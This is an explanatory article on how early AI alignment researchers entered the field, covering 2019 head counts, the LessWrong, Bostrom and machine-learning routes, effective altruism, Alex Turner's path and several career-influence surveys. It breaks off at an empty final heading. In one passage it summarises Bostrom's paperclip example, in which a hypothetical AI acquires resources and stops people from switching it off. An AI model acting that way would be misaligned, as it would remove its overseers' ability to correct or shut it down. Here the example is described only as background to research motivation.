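# How early AI alignment researchers say they entered the field

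## The field by 2019, the three routes and the stages of entry

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, especially systems more capable than people. The worry behind it is much older than the research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer machines, which would soon leave human intelligence behind. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, regards most writing on the subject before 2000 as speculation. More formal work came in the following decade, chiefly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford. Both treated an advanced AI as an agent that pursues a goal as fully as it can, and asked what would happen if its makers got the goal slightly wrong.

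Alignment is also called AI safety or AI existential safety, though the terms don't mean exactly the same thing. Burden calls a system aligned if it acts on the values of somebody in particular, who may be one person, an organisation or all of humanity. Existential safety is the wider aim of preventing AI from doing harm on the scale of human extinction.

By the end of 2019, perhaps fifty people did AI alignment research full-time. Their own accounts are the main evidence of how they entered the field. People who ask how they did so usually have three answers in mind: the researchers read Yudkowsky, read Bostrom, or were already machine learning researchers.

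### How many people there were

The most direct count near 2019 appears in *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety*, a question thread on LessWrong, an internet forum on reasoning and AI. One participant's spreadsheet listed 37 researchers with a safety focus in September 2018, most of them at PhD level or above and most concerned with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people in all kinds of tasks. The 37 did not include anyone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Another 38 people spent part of their time on safety.

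MIRI's researchers probably add ten or fifteen to the full-time total, assuming the institute was about as large then as *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 post, estimates it was four years later. That brings the total to about fifty, the same number the news site Vox gave for full-time technical researchers in 2020.

This figure is rough, and insiders had trouble improving on it. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, estimated that its Berkeley branch had the equivalent of 8 to 11 alignment researchers in 2018. Even this count was difficult, because new doctoral students arrived in August and some of the summer interns stayed on. The same person was not sure they could name everyone on the safety team at OpenAI, the San Francisco AI company.

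Curves fitted to later data are a worse guide. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 600 in 2025, and it extends its estimates back to 2010. But it assumes that each organisation has been its 2025 size since it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010 because there were 30 in 2025. A reader who was around in 2015 would have guessed that the whole field had at most 30 people that year. The curve shows about 50, which its author agreed was too many.

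Fifty people make a very small field. Another participant in the LessWrong thread guessed that some 10,000 researchers were advancing AI in general in 2018, give or take a factor of ten, which works out at one full-time alignment researcher for every two hundred of them. It also makes percentages jumpy. Move five people from one route to another and each share shifts by ten points, before anyone has begun to argue about where the field stops. (They do argue: *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, for one, leaves out related work in mainstream computer science, and some of the people who might have entered from that side go with it.)

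### Three routes and a fourth

A route is the institution, text or discipline through which a person reached alignment work. The oldest route is through the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that later became MIRI. The institute set out to build a safe advanced AI. Yudkowsky wrote about Friendly AI, a system whose actions would on the whole benefit humanity and which would refine its own idea of friendliness from experience. He then proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, where their wishes would then agree. The institute turned from hastening advanced AI to worrying about it, though Burden cannot say exactly when. It changed its name in 2013, though Burden gives the year as 2012.

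Yudkowsky also had readers who had no involvement with the institute. His blog essays on how to reason well, the Sequences, grew into the forum LessWrong, which opened in 2009. The people and groups that formed around the forum make up what its members call the rationalist community. Between 2010 and 2015 he also published an online novel in instalments, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), whose hero thinks like a scientist. HPMOR is not about AI, but some of its readers went on to the Sequences, and from there to Yudkowsky's arguments about machines.

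Bostrom worked at the University of Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including threats from advanced AI. The institute closed in 2024. Much of the case for alignment research rests on two of his ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have admirable aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with quite different goals will have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and stopping people from interfering. Bostrom's stock example is a system whose only task is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would do best by turning the Earth into a paperclip factory and making sure nobody could switch it off first.

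In 2014 Bostrom brought these arguments together in *Superintelligence*, a book about the risks of AI that exceeds human ability. The press covered it, Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Burden thinks the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. Sales and famous admirers are not evidence of how many early researchers the book influenced. Burden describes it as collecting the thought of the previous decade, including Yudkowsky's, so the book and Yudkowsky's work are not entirely separate sources of ideas. Someone who had never read LessWrong could learn a fair number of its ideas from Bostrom.

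People could also enter the field through machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from examples, without having read either author. From 2012 better hardware allowed researchers to train much larger neural networks, and within a few years such networks recognised images well, played most Atari games at a human level and beat a world champion at Go. People who built these systems could see the pace of progress for themselves. Alignment research had been largely theoretical before 2014, but afterwards researchers had real systems to study and more of the work was experimental, so people with ordinary machine learning skills could contribute. There were also more places to do this work. DeepMind had existed in London since 2010, and OpenAI and CHAI both started around 2016. Burden credits both *Superintelligence* and deep learning with drawing talent and money to the field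 in these years, so people who arrived then may well have been influenced by both.

The three-way question leaves out effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. EA has student groups, conferences and a career-advice organisation, 80,000 Hours, which has long recommended work on AI risk. The largest early funder of alignment research, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also has close ties to EA. A person could hear of alignment at a student EA group, take advice from 80,000 Hours and live on a grant from Open Philanthropy, but could not report any of this with the three standard answers.

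*How to become an AI safety researcher*, a set of interviews, covers the careers of eleven researchers. One of them, Ethan Perez, was studying computer science and looking for a useful way to apply it when he came across 80,000 Hours' suggestion that machine learning research could do a lot of good. He tried it, enjoyed it and went on to a doctorate, during which he moved towards safety, particularly after reading a paper on debate as a safety method. Describing him as a machine learning researcher who took up alignment would be accurate but would omit why he was in machine learning. Three of the eleven named writing by 80,000 Hours as especially important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three named *Superintelligence*.

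In 2021, after the early period, about 450 of EA's roughly 2,000 most engaged members worked on AI safety, according to numbers collected in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. The same post gives an estimate of fewer than 100 full-time technical alignment researchers for that year, so most of the 450 must have been doing other AI safety work, perhaps policy or support, or doing research only part-time.

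### What it means to have come through somewhere

Saying that a researcher "came through LessWrong" may mean that they first read about AI risk there, changed their mind there, learned how to think there, or met a future employer there. It may also mean that they would now be doing something else without LessWrong, or only that the site was one step on their way into the field. "Came through FHI" is even vaguer, because it can describe both a member of Bostrom's staff and a stranger who bought his book.

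It helps to break entry into four stages:

1. First contact: the person meets the idea that advanced AI may be hard to align.
2. Conviction: the person comes to think that the problem matters, and matters enough to do something about.
3. Training: the person acquires the mathematics, the programming or the research skill that the work requires.
4. First alignment post or project: the person takes up a job, internship, grant or piece of research on the problem itself.

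The order of the stages is not fixed, and one route need not supply all four. Perez had much of his training before he had much interest in alignment, and the same must be true of anyone who enters from an established career in machine learning. William Saunders, another of the eleven, read rationalist and EA material as an undergraduate. He learned machine learning during a master's degree that had little to do with safety, and built up his skills during a year and a half at Google. He started working directly on alignment only after that, with a summer fellowship at MIRI and an internship at FHI, Bostrom's institute. He could accurately be said to have entered through LessWrong, effective altruism, machine learning or FHI.

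Vael Gates took the opposite route. Gates began a neuroscience doctorate at Berkeley in 2016, and an interest in computational models of cognition led to CHAI, an academic centre, where Gates first encountered effective altruism, the rationalist community and AI safety. (Gates has moved towards building up the field and asks not to be counted as a safety researcher.) A researcher's ties to the rationalists may therefore be a result of having entered through a university, and a survey that records only present affiliations will get the order wrong.

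The four stages also differ in how easily they can be checked. A first post generally leaves a record, in a staff list or an author line, but the record shows where a person found an opening, which may have little to do with why they wanted one. Conviction is closest to what most people mean when they ask how someone got into the field, but it happens in private, often gradually, and the person reporting it has usually had years to turn it into a story.

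### Alex Turner's path

Alex Turner, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, is a useful case because he wrote about his entry into the field as it happened. He started a doctorate in Oregon in the autumn of 2016, and his first research was in computational chemistry, not alignment.

Turner discovered HPMOR around that time. In *Interpersonal Approaches for X-Risk Education*, a LessWrong post from the second year of his doctorate, he dates the discovery to a year earlier. After the novel he read the Sequences, and then articles on alignment and on coherent extrapolated volition. By then he thought the problem was serious, but he still felt no personal need to act, even though he had also read the popular account of AI on the blog Wait But Why and various LessWrong posts about "malevolent genies". That changed when he read *Superintelligence*, after which he regarded alignment as "basically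 The Problem". In a reply under the post, he attributed much of this to the book's length, which had made him think seriously about the matter for an extended period.

Although convinced, Turner was not yet working on alignment, as he told a commenter who seemed to take him for an alignment researcher. He was unsure whether he could do the work, and wondered whether a second-year doctoral student was too late to start learning the mathematics. In his early comments on LessWrong, he reported that his university taught nothing on AI safety and that he had approached two professors interested in AI, both of whom dismissed alignment work. He planned to spend his free time on MIRI's reading list instead, and did so, starting with an introduction to set theory and continuing through linear algebra, statistics and analysis.

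CHAI was advertising summer internships for 2018, and applicants needed a strong mathematical background and a research proposal. Turner says he had not read any results in the field. He opened a paper that listed open problems in AI safety, picked the one that interested him most, had an idea, tried hard to refute it and sent it in. At about the same time he attended a workshop of the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation within the rationalist community. One of its founders, Anna Salamon, asked him why he was working on molecules if he cared so much about AI, and he had no good answer. CHAI accepted him. His adviser did not share his view of the problem, so he found another adviser and gave up a paid research position, with no promise of funding after the summer. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, written at the end of his doctorate, he recalls deciding that he would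 rather "get expelled" than miss the internship.

Turner's route into the field depends on which stage of entry is counted. He first met the idea in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and the essays he read after it, which counts as the LessWrong route, but it was Bostrom who convinced him. His training is harder to assign, because MIRI supplied the syllabus but he worked through it as a doctoral student, at a university that taught him nothing about AI safety but kept him in a position to study it. His first alignment project was at CHAI, a research centre in a computer science department, which counts as academic AI. Someone who read only his curriculum vitae would see a doctoral student who took an internship at Berkeley, and would very likely not guess that the novel played a part.

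Turner thought that if someone had handed him *Superintelligence* a year earlier, he would probably have got stuck on the words he did not know and failed to take the problem seriously. If he is right, the book would have had no effect on him without the novel and the Sequences, so it makes little sense to divide the credit among them. He allowed that he might be generalising too much from his own case.

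Others in the discussion were more willing to generalise. Oliver Habryka, who helped to run LessWrong, thought many of the most promising newcomers of the previous five years had started on alignment in much the same way as Turner. A commenter who worked in the field replied that HPMOR put many people off and that *Superintelligence* was the better book to give them. Neither had counted anybody, and the discussion was on LessWrong, where people who had entered the field through the site were bound to be overrepresented.

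Turner's accounts disagree somewhat on dates. In the interview collection, he reads HPMOR in 2016 "during college" and *Superintelligence* in 2017. But if he read HPMOR a year before some point in his second doctoral year, he read it in autumn 2016 at the earliest, after he had left college, unless he was rounding. Elsewhere he places his conviction in early 2018. The dates differ only by months and the order of events never changes, so the discrepancies don't affect how his case is coded. Dating errors are likely to be larger for someone who entered in 2005 and first told the story in 2020.

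### Who counts as early, and what counts as an account

An early researcher is someone who was doing alignment work by the end of 2019. Reading about the problem or preparing to work on it does not count. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* similarly excludes people who are still "skilling up" for a role. By this definition, Turner entered the field in the summer of 2018, after he wrote his post about HPMOR.

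The cutoff excludes most of the people now in the field. If about fifty people worked on alignment full-time around 2019 and about 600 did technical safety work in 2025, then more than nine in ten of the 2025 researchers were not among the fifty, even if none of the fifty had left. A survey of the present field therefore mostly covers people who came later, so its results can be compared with the early group but do not describe it.

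In a first-hand account, a researcher describes their own entry in their own words, whether in a post, as Turner did, a recorded interview or a written survey answer. The paragraph about Turner in the interview collection ranks lower because it is an interviewer's summary, and the trouble over "during college" suggests that this ranking is right. First-hand accounts written at the time deserve more trust than later recollections because the writer did not yet know how things would turn out. Turner, for example, credited *Superintelligence* before he had any career in alignment to explain. Few early researchers left accounts from the time. Staff lists and publication records can date a researcher's first position more reliably than memory, although they are not first-hand accounts.

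## Open Philanthropy's surveys of what influenced people's careers

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy asked a couple of hundred people what had shaped their careers. It had funded many of the groups, conferences and workshops that drew people towards alignment and related work, and wanted to know which had made a difference. In 2023 it asked a larger group similar questions. Respondents gave first-hand accounts, but Open Philanthropy has mostly published counts of their answers.

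Both surveys covered people doing or considering what Open Philanthropy called longtermist priority work, not alignment researchers specifically. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Many of the respondents worked, or planned to work, on AI risk, pandemic protection, or the growth of effective altruism and the communities around it.

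### Whom Open Philanthropy invited in 2020

The 2020 survey was by invitation only. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, the first of seven posts on the results, explains that most invitations went to people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers knew and expected to do a great deal of good. The advisers were well-connected people in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and community-building, and some worked at organisations that the survey asked about.

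The ideal invitee met four conditions, though a few respondents did not meet them all:

1. The person did longtermist priority work or was interested in it.
2. The person's career looked unusually valuable. As a rough test, an adviser should be willing to sacrifice a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep this person from being barred from the field.
3. The advisers' opinion of the person's career had risen substantially since mid-2017.
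4. The person knew effective altruism or neighbouring ideas well enough, or had close enough ties to somebody in the community, not to find such a searching questionnaire odd.

The third condition made veterans less likely to be included. Open Philanthropy cared most about what had been bringing people in recently, so it tended to pass over people it had already rated highly before 2017 and people who had been around for years without making a new impression. A researcher who joined the Singularity Institute in 2008 would probably have been passed over for one of these reasons. Rose thinks most of the influences in the data date from 2015 to 2018.

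The fourth condition made machine learning researchers less likely to be invited if they had started working on alignment without meeting any effective altruists.

Of the 242 people invited, 217 completed the survey, a high response rate given that it took about three hours. Open Philanthropy offered each respondent $200, payable to them or to a charity. With so few responses missing, nonresponse cannot have changed the results much, but the choice of whom to invite could have affected them far more.

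In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, Rose (2021) sorted the 217 respondents by the work they seemed likely to do next, with separate categories for technical AI work, AI policy, and other AI jobs such as forecasting. Other categories covered general policy, research on which global problems matter most, and building the effective altruism and rationalist communities. About 15% had a clear interest in two or more areas, and Rose had to judge where to put them. Many others were young and undecided. Of the whole group, 39% held a doctorate or were studying for one, and 68% had studied a science, engineering or mathematical subject.

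If about fifty people worked on alignment full-time at the end of 2019, then more than three-quarters of the respondents were not full-time alignment researchers in the early period, even if all fifty took part. Open Philanthropy did not publish separate results on what influenced those who were.

### Four ways of counting an influence

The questionnaire began openly. Respondents wrote a short account of how they had come to their work, and then listed anything since their early teens that had raised their "expected positive impact" on the world above that of people with similar abilities and backgrounds. From their own lists they picked the four factors that had mattered most. (About twenty people who tested the survey picked five.)

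This produced 867 entries, ranging from a conversation with a named friend to medical school to a generally altruistic outlook. The survey team grouped entries that meant the same thing and calculated each item's share of the 867. If an entry covered two things, they split the credit, so a workshop run jointly by MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) counted as half a point for each organisation. From the same free-text answers, the team also calculated a cruder measure, the share of respondents who mentioned an item at all, however small its effect.

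For the third measure, the team listed 34 organisations, pieces of writing and meeting places, and asked how each had affected the respondent. "Slightly helped" added 1 point to an item, "helped" added 3 and "helped a lot" added 10. The equivalent answers for harm subtracted 1, 3 or 10. Respondents could use each of the two extreme answers at most three times. If they gave more than one answer for an item, the team took the average, so "slightly hindered" and "helped" together gave (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 point. An item's score was its share of all the points. The choice of scale greatly affects the result, since one person whom a book helped a lot counts as much as ten whom it helped slightly. The team accepted that others might prefer different numbers.

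Finally, respondents chose the three items from the list that had helped them most. The fourth measure is each item's share of those choices.

Open Philanthropy calculated all four measures twice, once with every respondent counting equally and once with weights. A respondent's weight was the advisers' rough estimate of how much good that person's career would do, so that one person with a weight of 20 counted for as much as two people with a weight of 10. For the ratings, if *w*ᵣ is the weight of respondent *r* and *p*ᵣᵢ is the number of points that *r* gave to item *i*, then

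score of item *i* = Σᵣ *w*ᵣ*p*ᵣᵢ ÷ Σⱼ Σᵣ *w*ᵣ*p*ᵣⱼ

where the sum at the bottom runs over all items *j*, including any that respondents added themselves. To take invented numbers, a person with a weight of 100 who says that OpenAI "helped" adds 300 to OpenAI's total, while a person with a weight of 10 who says that LessWrong "helped a lot" adds only 100 to LessWrong's.

Weighting responses is useful to a funder, which wants to know what influenced the people it expects most from. The unweighted results are a better guide to how people entered a field because they count each person once. Most of the rankings Open Philanthropy discussed are weighted, but it reports that the weighted and unweighted rankings differed only moderately, with a handful of exceptions. The clearest exception was OpenAI, which scored much better with weights because its employees tended to receive high weights and to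 say that their employer had increased their impact.

For some items, rank depended more on whether respondents saw a list than on the weights. Effective altruism groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours when respondents answered from memory, but came fourth on one measure and seventh on the other when they answered from the list of 34. Open Philanthropy rose from thirteenth or fifteenth without the list to first or second with it. Open Philanthropy could see who had given which answer, and respondents may also have been crediting it for things it had paid for. The survey team advised readers to more or less ignore its rank.

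The team also looked closely at fifty respondents and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves. These people had named an organisation, text or meeting place among their four most important factors, but when choosing three items from the list, they preferred something they had not named. A list can remind people of real influences they had forgotten, but it can also lead them to answer an easier question, such as whether they like the organisation. The team could not tell which had happened more often and recommended giving the four measures about equal weight. The unprompted answers seem safer evidence of how people entered a field because nobody had suggested them, though respondents knew who was asking and why.

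### The influences that scored highest

Rose names seven influences that did well on most of the measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), local and university effective altruism groups, FHI, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. CEA supports the movement and got most of its points from the conferences it runs. Singer is a moral philosopher whose arguments about helping the poor and about animals long predate effective altruism. OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong formed a second tier, which matched or beat the top seven on some measures and did worse on others.

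Open Philanthropy did not rank items within either tier. It published scores only for the top ten items on each measure, because it feared that readers would judge low scorers more harshly than the evidence justified. The survey therefore puts Yudkowsky and Bostrom in the same top group and does not show which of them mattered more.

LessWrong's lower position is weaker evidence about the LessWrong route than it appears, because the team divided that route among Yudkowsky's writing, LessWrong before 2017, LessWrong under its later management, CFAR and MIRI. It also asked respondents not to credit the forum for what Yudkowsky had written. Somebody who read the Sequences on LessWrong in 2013, took part in the discussions and then went to a CFAR workshop would have had to spread the credit over three or four items, and might reasonably have given most of it to Yudkowsky. The team divided the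 Oxford route into fewer items, FHI and Bostrom's works. MIRI appears in neither tier, even with half the credit for the workshops it ran with CFAR.

The differences between items were also smaller than Open Philanthropy had expected. Before the survey, it thought it plausible that a few efforts had been over a hundred times as influential as the rest. In the ratings, the highest-scoring items received about forty times as many points as the lowest, and none received more than 10% of the total. The free lists were even more scattered. FHI, CEA and CFAR took third to fifth place in the unweighted count, although each was among the four main factors for fewer than sixteen of the 217 respondents. The order could have changed if two or three people had remembered differently.

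Respondents gave organisations 60–70% of the credit they assigned among the 34 items, books and other writing 20–30%, and groups and discussion forums 10–20%. On the free lists, the only measure that allows a comparison with individual people, organisations received roughly 40%, people the respondent knew or had spoken to 30%, writing 15% and groups 10%. A few individuals received as much credit as whole organisations just for giving advice and making introductions. People are usually asked whether they read Yudkowsky or Bostrom, which leaves out the friends and colleagues who, by this measure, mattered about twice as much as all writing combined.

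Local effective altruism groups scored highly when respondents named their influences unprompted. In total, 155 respondents had some contact with a local group, and they mentioned 66 different ones. University groups earned between 65% and 75% of the points that went to groups. Those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard earned 44% unweighted and 53% weighted. However, a fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited, and some said that doing so was how the group had affected them. For these people, the group was partly a result of their commitment and can hardly have been its only source.

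The team classed ten of the 34 items as rationalist or close to it. These drew reports of dislike and of harm more often than the other items did. There were exceptions, and the effect on overall scores was small, because answers reporting harm made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few items. Yudkowsky's writing was still in the top tier. But as Rose points out, the survey is mainly a collection of success stories, and anyone whom a rationalist text or workshop had driven away entirely would not have been invited to take it. If HPMOR put many people off, as one of Turner's commenters claimed, these results could not show it.

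### How respondents first heard of the ideas

Open Philanthropy also asked how respondents had first come across effective altruism or related ideas, including longtermism, work on global catastrophes, and the parts of rationalist thought that deal with improving the world. Someone who discovered effective charities in 2012 and AI alignment in 2016 would be counted as making first contact in 2012, through the charities. The results therefore describe first contact with any of these ideas, of which alignment was only one.

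The median year of first contact was 2015, which the team estimated from respondents' ages, and the median age was 20. Most people then took two to four years to attract the attention of Open Philanthropy's advisers. Half the respondents first heard of any of these ideas in 2015 or later, when most of Yudkowsky's essays had been online for years and *Superintelligence* had been published, so they had more possible sources than anyone who entered in 2005.

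Another person was involved in 79 of the 217 first contacts (36%), including cases in which a friend only mentioned a book or website. The survey team applied a stricter test before classing personal contact as the actual source, and about a quarter of respondents met it. If a friend casually recommended HPMOR and the respondent loved it and went on to spend a lot of time on LessWrong, the team counted HPMOR as the source, because anybody might have made the recommendation. This rule is defensible, but it gives texts some of the credit that could go to people. Personal contact was still the most common source, though no single person introduced more than two of the respondents.

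Bostrom's writings introduced fewer respondents to the ideas than school and university classes did, and classes introduced only about 4%. Yet his works were among the top seven influences overall. Most likely, people usually read him after hearing of the ideas elsewhere, and his work then changed what they believed or did about them. Turner's path fits this pattern. A survey limited to first contact would have greatly underrated Bostrom's influence and given a funder very little information about what convinced people.

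Nearly all of the classes were in philosophy. Only one respondent reported meeting the ideas in a computer science class.

The team recorded two or three first sources for about 15% of respondents, who either could not say which had come first or had met several at about the same time. Thirteen of the 217 respondents described finding two bodies of ideas independently and learning only later that they were connected, often rationality and effective altruism, or Bostrom and effective altruism. The true number is probably higher, because the team had not asked about this and noticed it only while reading the answers.

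### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023 with 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and community-building organisations, and promising early-career people. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) reports the results, along with some life stories hand-picked by its author. The author funds capacity-building work for the same funder and uses the figures to argue that more people should do it.

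Respondents again listed, without prompting, the four influences that had mattered most to their careers. This time the funder published the number of people behind each item. The rows that bear most closely on the routes into alignment are these:

| Influence | Respondents who listed it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
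| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| LessWrong itself (included in Lightcone) | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| FHI | 9 | 3% |
| Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation | 9 | 3% |
| SERI MATS, a research training programme | 6 | 2% |

The 2023 percentages are shares of respondents, and each respondent could name up to four influences, so the figures need not add up to 100%. If everyone had named four and the funder had published every answer, they would add up to 400%. The published rows, including those omitted here, add up to about 130%. Roughly two-thirds of the possible answers are therefore missing, because they were rare or personal (such as "my partner") or because some people named fewer than four. For the same kind of question in 2020, the percentages are shares of all entries.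 An influence that every respondent named would have scored about 25% in 2020 and 100% in 2023, so the two sets of figures can't be compared without conversion.

The rows also can't be added together to count people, because one respondent may have listed both Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong. The number who named at least one of the two is 37 if everyone who named LessWrong also named Yudkowsky's writing, and 49 if nobody named both. For Bostrom's writing and FHI, the number is between 12 and 21. More of these respondents therefore credited Yudkowsky or his forum than credited Bostrom or his institute, however much the answers overlapped. University groups alone had more mentions than either pair.

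The sampling is a bigger reason for caution than the arithmetic. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the funder found its respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the very organisations whose influence it was measuring, and they may have had its grantees in mind when they answered. A student whom a university group put forward for the survey, for example, is likely to name a university group as an influence. The same problem affects the post's headline finding that 60% of respondents listed a programme or organisation that the funder was supporting.

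The main problem with using these surveys for a history of the early field is that the answers mostly record influences from 2020 to 2022. Redwood Research and SERI MATS both began in 2021, so they cannot have brought anyone into alignment before 2020. Ord's writing ties with Bostrom's in the table, but *The Precipice*, Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, was not published until 2020. Someone who wanted a serious book on the subject in 2015 would have been much more likely to read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

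The influences seem to change quickly. CFAR was fourth in the unweighted free lists of 2020 but has no row in the published list for 2023, and FHI fell from fifth place to about thirteenth. Some of this could be due to the different samples, and some to the way Open Philanthropy grouped the answers. CEA, for example, seems to have fallen sharply between the surveys, but the 2023 list counts its conferences separately, and they did very well. Even so, if an organisation can drop from fourth place off the list in three years, the 2023 order is a poor guide to what influenced people a decade earlier. Open Philanthropy's staff also report that many more people reached AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, whereas newer entrants more often encounter AI safety directly.

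### Where machine learning would have appeared

Neither published list has an item for ordinary training in machine learning. OpenAI comes closest in the 2020 results, but its score mostly reflects what its own employees thought it had done for them. The closest item in the 2023 list, named by seven respondents, is a pair of bootcamps at Redwood Research that taught technical skills to people already interested in alignment.

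Respondents could list a degree or a research job among their four main factors, and some may have done so in 2020. About half of the 867 entries had no clear connection with effective altruism or anything close to it. The survey team kept these in one large category, which would group a doctorate in machine learning with a supportive family and an open mind. The team also looked for popular influences it had not anticipated, but only among things related to effective altruism. The closest it found was the blog Wait But Why, which influenced only a few people.

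The wording of the question also made respondents less likely to mention their technical training. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what had set respondents apart from their peers, and it asked them not to list things like going to university if most of their peers had done the same. A computer scientist whose peers were also computer scientists could easily conclude that learning machine learning did not count, even if alignment work would have been impossible without it. Ethan Perez, whom 80,000 Hours prompted to try machine learning research, could truthfully have answered "80,000 Hours" and left out the years he spent learning to do the work.

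The mixture of occupations also makes the high scores hard to interpret. Singer's writing may be in the top tier because of respondents who work on building the effective altruism movement, and university groups may have mattered more to future policy staff than to future researchers. Nobody outside Open Philanthropy can check this without separate results for technical AI work. The surveys show that Yudkowsky, Bostrom, FHI and effective altruism organisations all influenced the wider circle that Open Philanthropy knew and supported. They do not estimate how many early alignment researchers came from machine learning, and a low count for that route would be weak evidence that few people took it, because the question steered respondents away from mentioning it.

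## Community surveys and career-advising data

Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask about their careers, but effective altruists and LessWrong readers have run surveys that anyone could answer, and these reached thousands of people whom no funder had heard of. The EA Survey has come out every year or two since 2014, and LessWrong's users have surveyed one another on and off since 2009. 80,000 Hours keeps track of people whose careers it thinks it has changed. These sources cover the right years and show how people found the communities in which many alignment researchers first heard about alignment, though none was designed to study how those researchers entered the field.

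### How people first heard of effective altruism

The EA Survey asks respondents where they first heard of effective altruism, and they pick one answer from a list. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* is that research organisation's analysis of a survey that went out in September and October, very near the end of the early period, and 2,137 people answered the question. A year later, in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 1,912 did. The next round was Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*. The three answers that matter most here came out as follows, with 2018 for comparison:

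| Survey year | Personal contact | 80,000 Hours | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16% | 8% | 12% |
| 2019 | 14% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 2020 | 16.3% | 12.8% | about 8% |
| 2022 | 22.6% | 13.5% | under 10% |

The answer options changed slightly between years, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. The 2020 figure for LessWrong is calculated from a reported drop of 1.4 to 1.9 points since 2019.

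LessWrong's decline as a source had begun well before 2018. In the first EA Survey, in 2014, it was the largest source, at 39.1%. That number is probably too high, because LessWrong readers were much more likely to see the survey. A critic commenting on *The 2014 survey of effective altruists results and analysis* pointed out that LessWrong had advertised the survey on its main page, while Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity, had not emailed it to its members.

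A change in advertising can't explain the whole decline, because the same pattern appears within a single survey when Rethink Priorities sorts respondents by the year they joined. *EA Survey 2018* reports that LessWrong accounted for very large shares of the people who joined up to about 2015 and smaller shares after that. *EA Survey 2017 Series*, by Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford, had already noted that by 2016 LessWrong was no longer among the five most common ways people were introduced to effective altruism. Comparisons by joining year have their own weakness, since the people who joined in 2012 and still answer surveys in 2019 are the ones who stayed, and LessWrong readers may have stayed longer than others. But the difference would have to be implausibly large to produce a trend this steep.

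People doing alignment research by the end of 2019 had usually encountered these ideas some years earlier, so the older cohorts are the better comparison for those who were effective altruists. The overall figure of 9.6% therefore probably understates LessWrong's role.

The LessWrong figure also understates the site's role because respondents could instead choose Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who had been one of LessWrong's best-known writers. In 2019, 6.8% chose the blog. Each person gave only one answer, so the two shares can be added, and they total 16.4%, more than personal contact. Of the 35 people who chose the blog and added a comment, a fifth mentioned LessWrong, some because they were unsure which of the two had come first. Whether LessWrong or personal contact was the most common way in therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the rationalist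 community.

HPMOR, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, was not on the list in 2019, but some respondents mentioned it in the comments. Of the 58 people who chose LessWrong and explained how they had come across it, 24% (about fourteen) mentioned the novel. Roughly eight people each mentioned an event or a local group, so for some, "LessWrong" included meeting people in person. In 2022, Sleegers and Moss found that HPMOR was the third most frequently named book, behind Peter Singer's books and *Doing Good Better*, an introduction to effective altruism by the philosopher William MacAskill.

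In 2019, only four people wrote in FHI as the place where they first heard of effective altruism, and two wrote in MIRI. Neither was an option on the list, and people given a list tend to choose from it, so these counts are certainly too low. Still, Bostrom hardly appears in the comments either, where one person mentioned him as a podcast guest. This agrees with what Open Philanthropy's respondents reported about first contact.

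A second survey question covers later influences. It asks which factors were important in getting a person involved, and respondents can choose as many as they like. In 2019 they chose 3.7 on average. Nearly half chose 80,000 Hours, about five times as many as had first heard of effective altruism there. EA Global, the movement's main conference, had introduced only 0.2% of respondents to effective altruism but was important to about 10%. Conferences mostly attract people who already know about the subject. LessWrong also had a higher share on this question than on the first, but here too its share fell, from 44% in 2014 to around 20% from 2017 on.

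80,000 Hours may have scored well in the 2020 survey partly because a quarter of the respondents had followed a link from its site. When Rethink Priorities removed these respondents, the share who had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours dropped from 12.8% to about 8%, and the share who called 80,000 Hours important dropped from about half to about 45%. Removing all of them overcorrects, because people whom 80,000 Hours introduced to effective altruism are especially likely to follow its links. The true share who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours is presumably between about 8% and 12.8%. The comparison is mainly useful for showing how much one prominent link can change the results of an open survey.

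### Effective altruists with experience in AI safety

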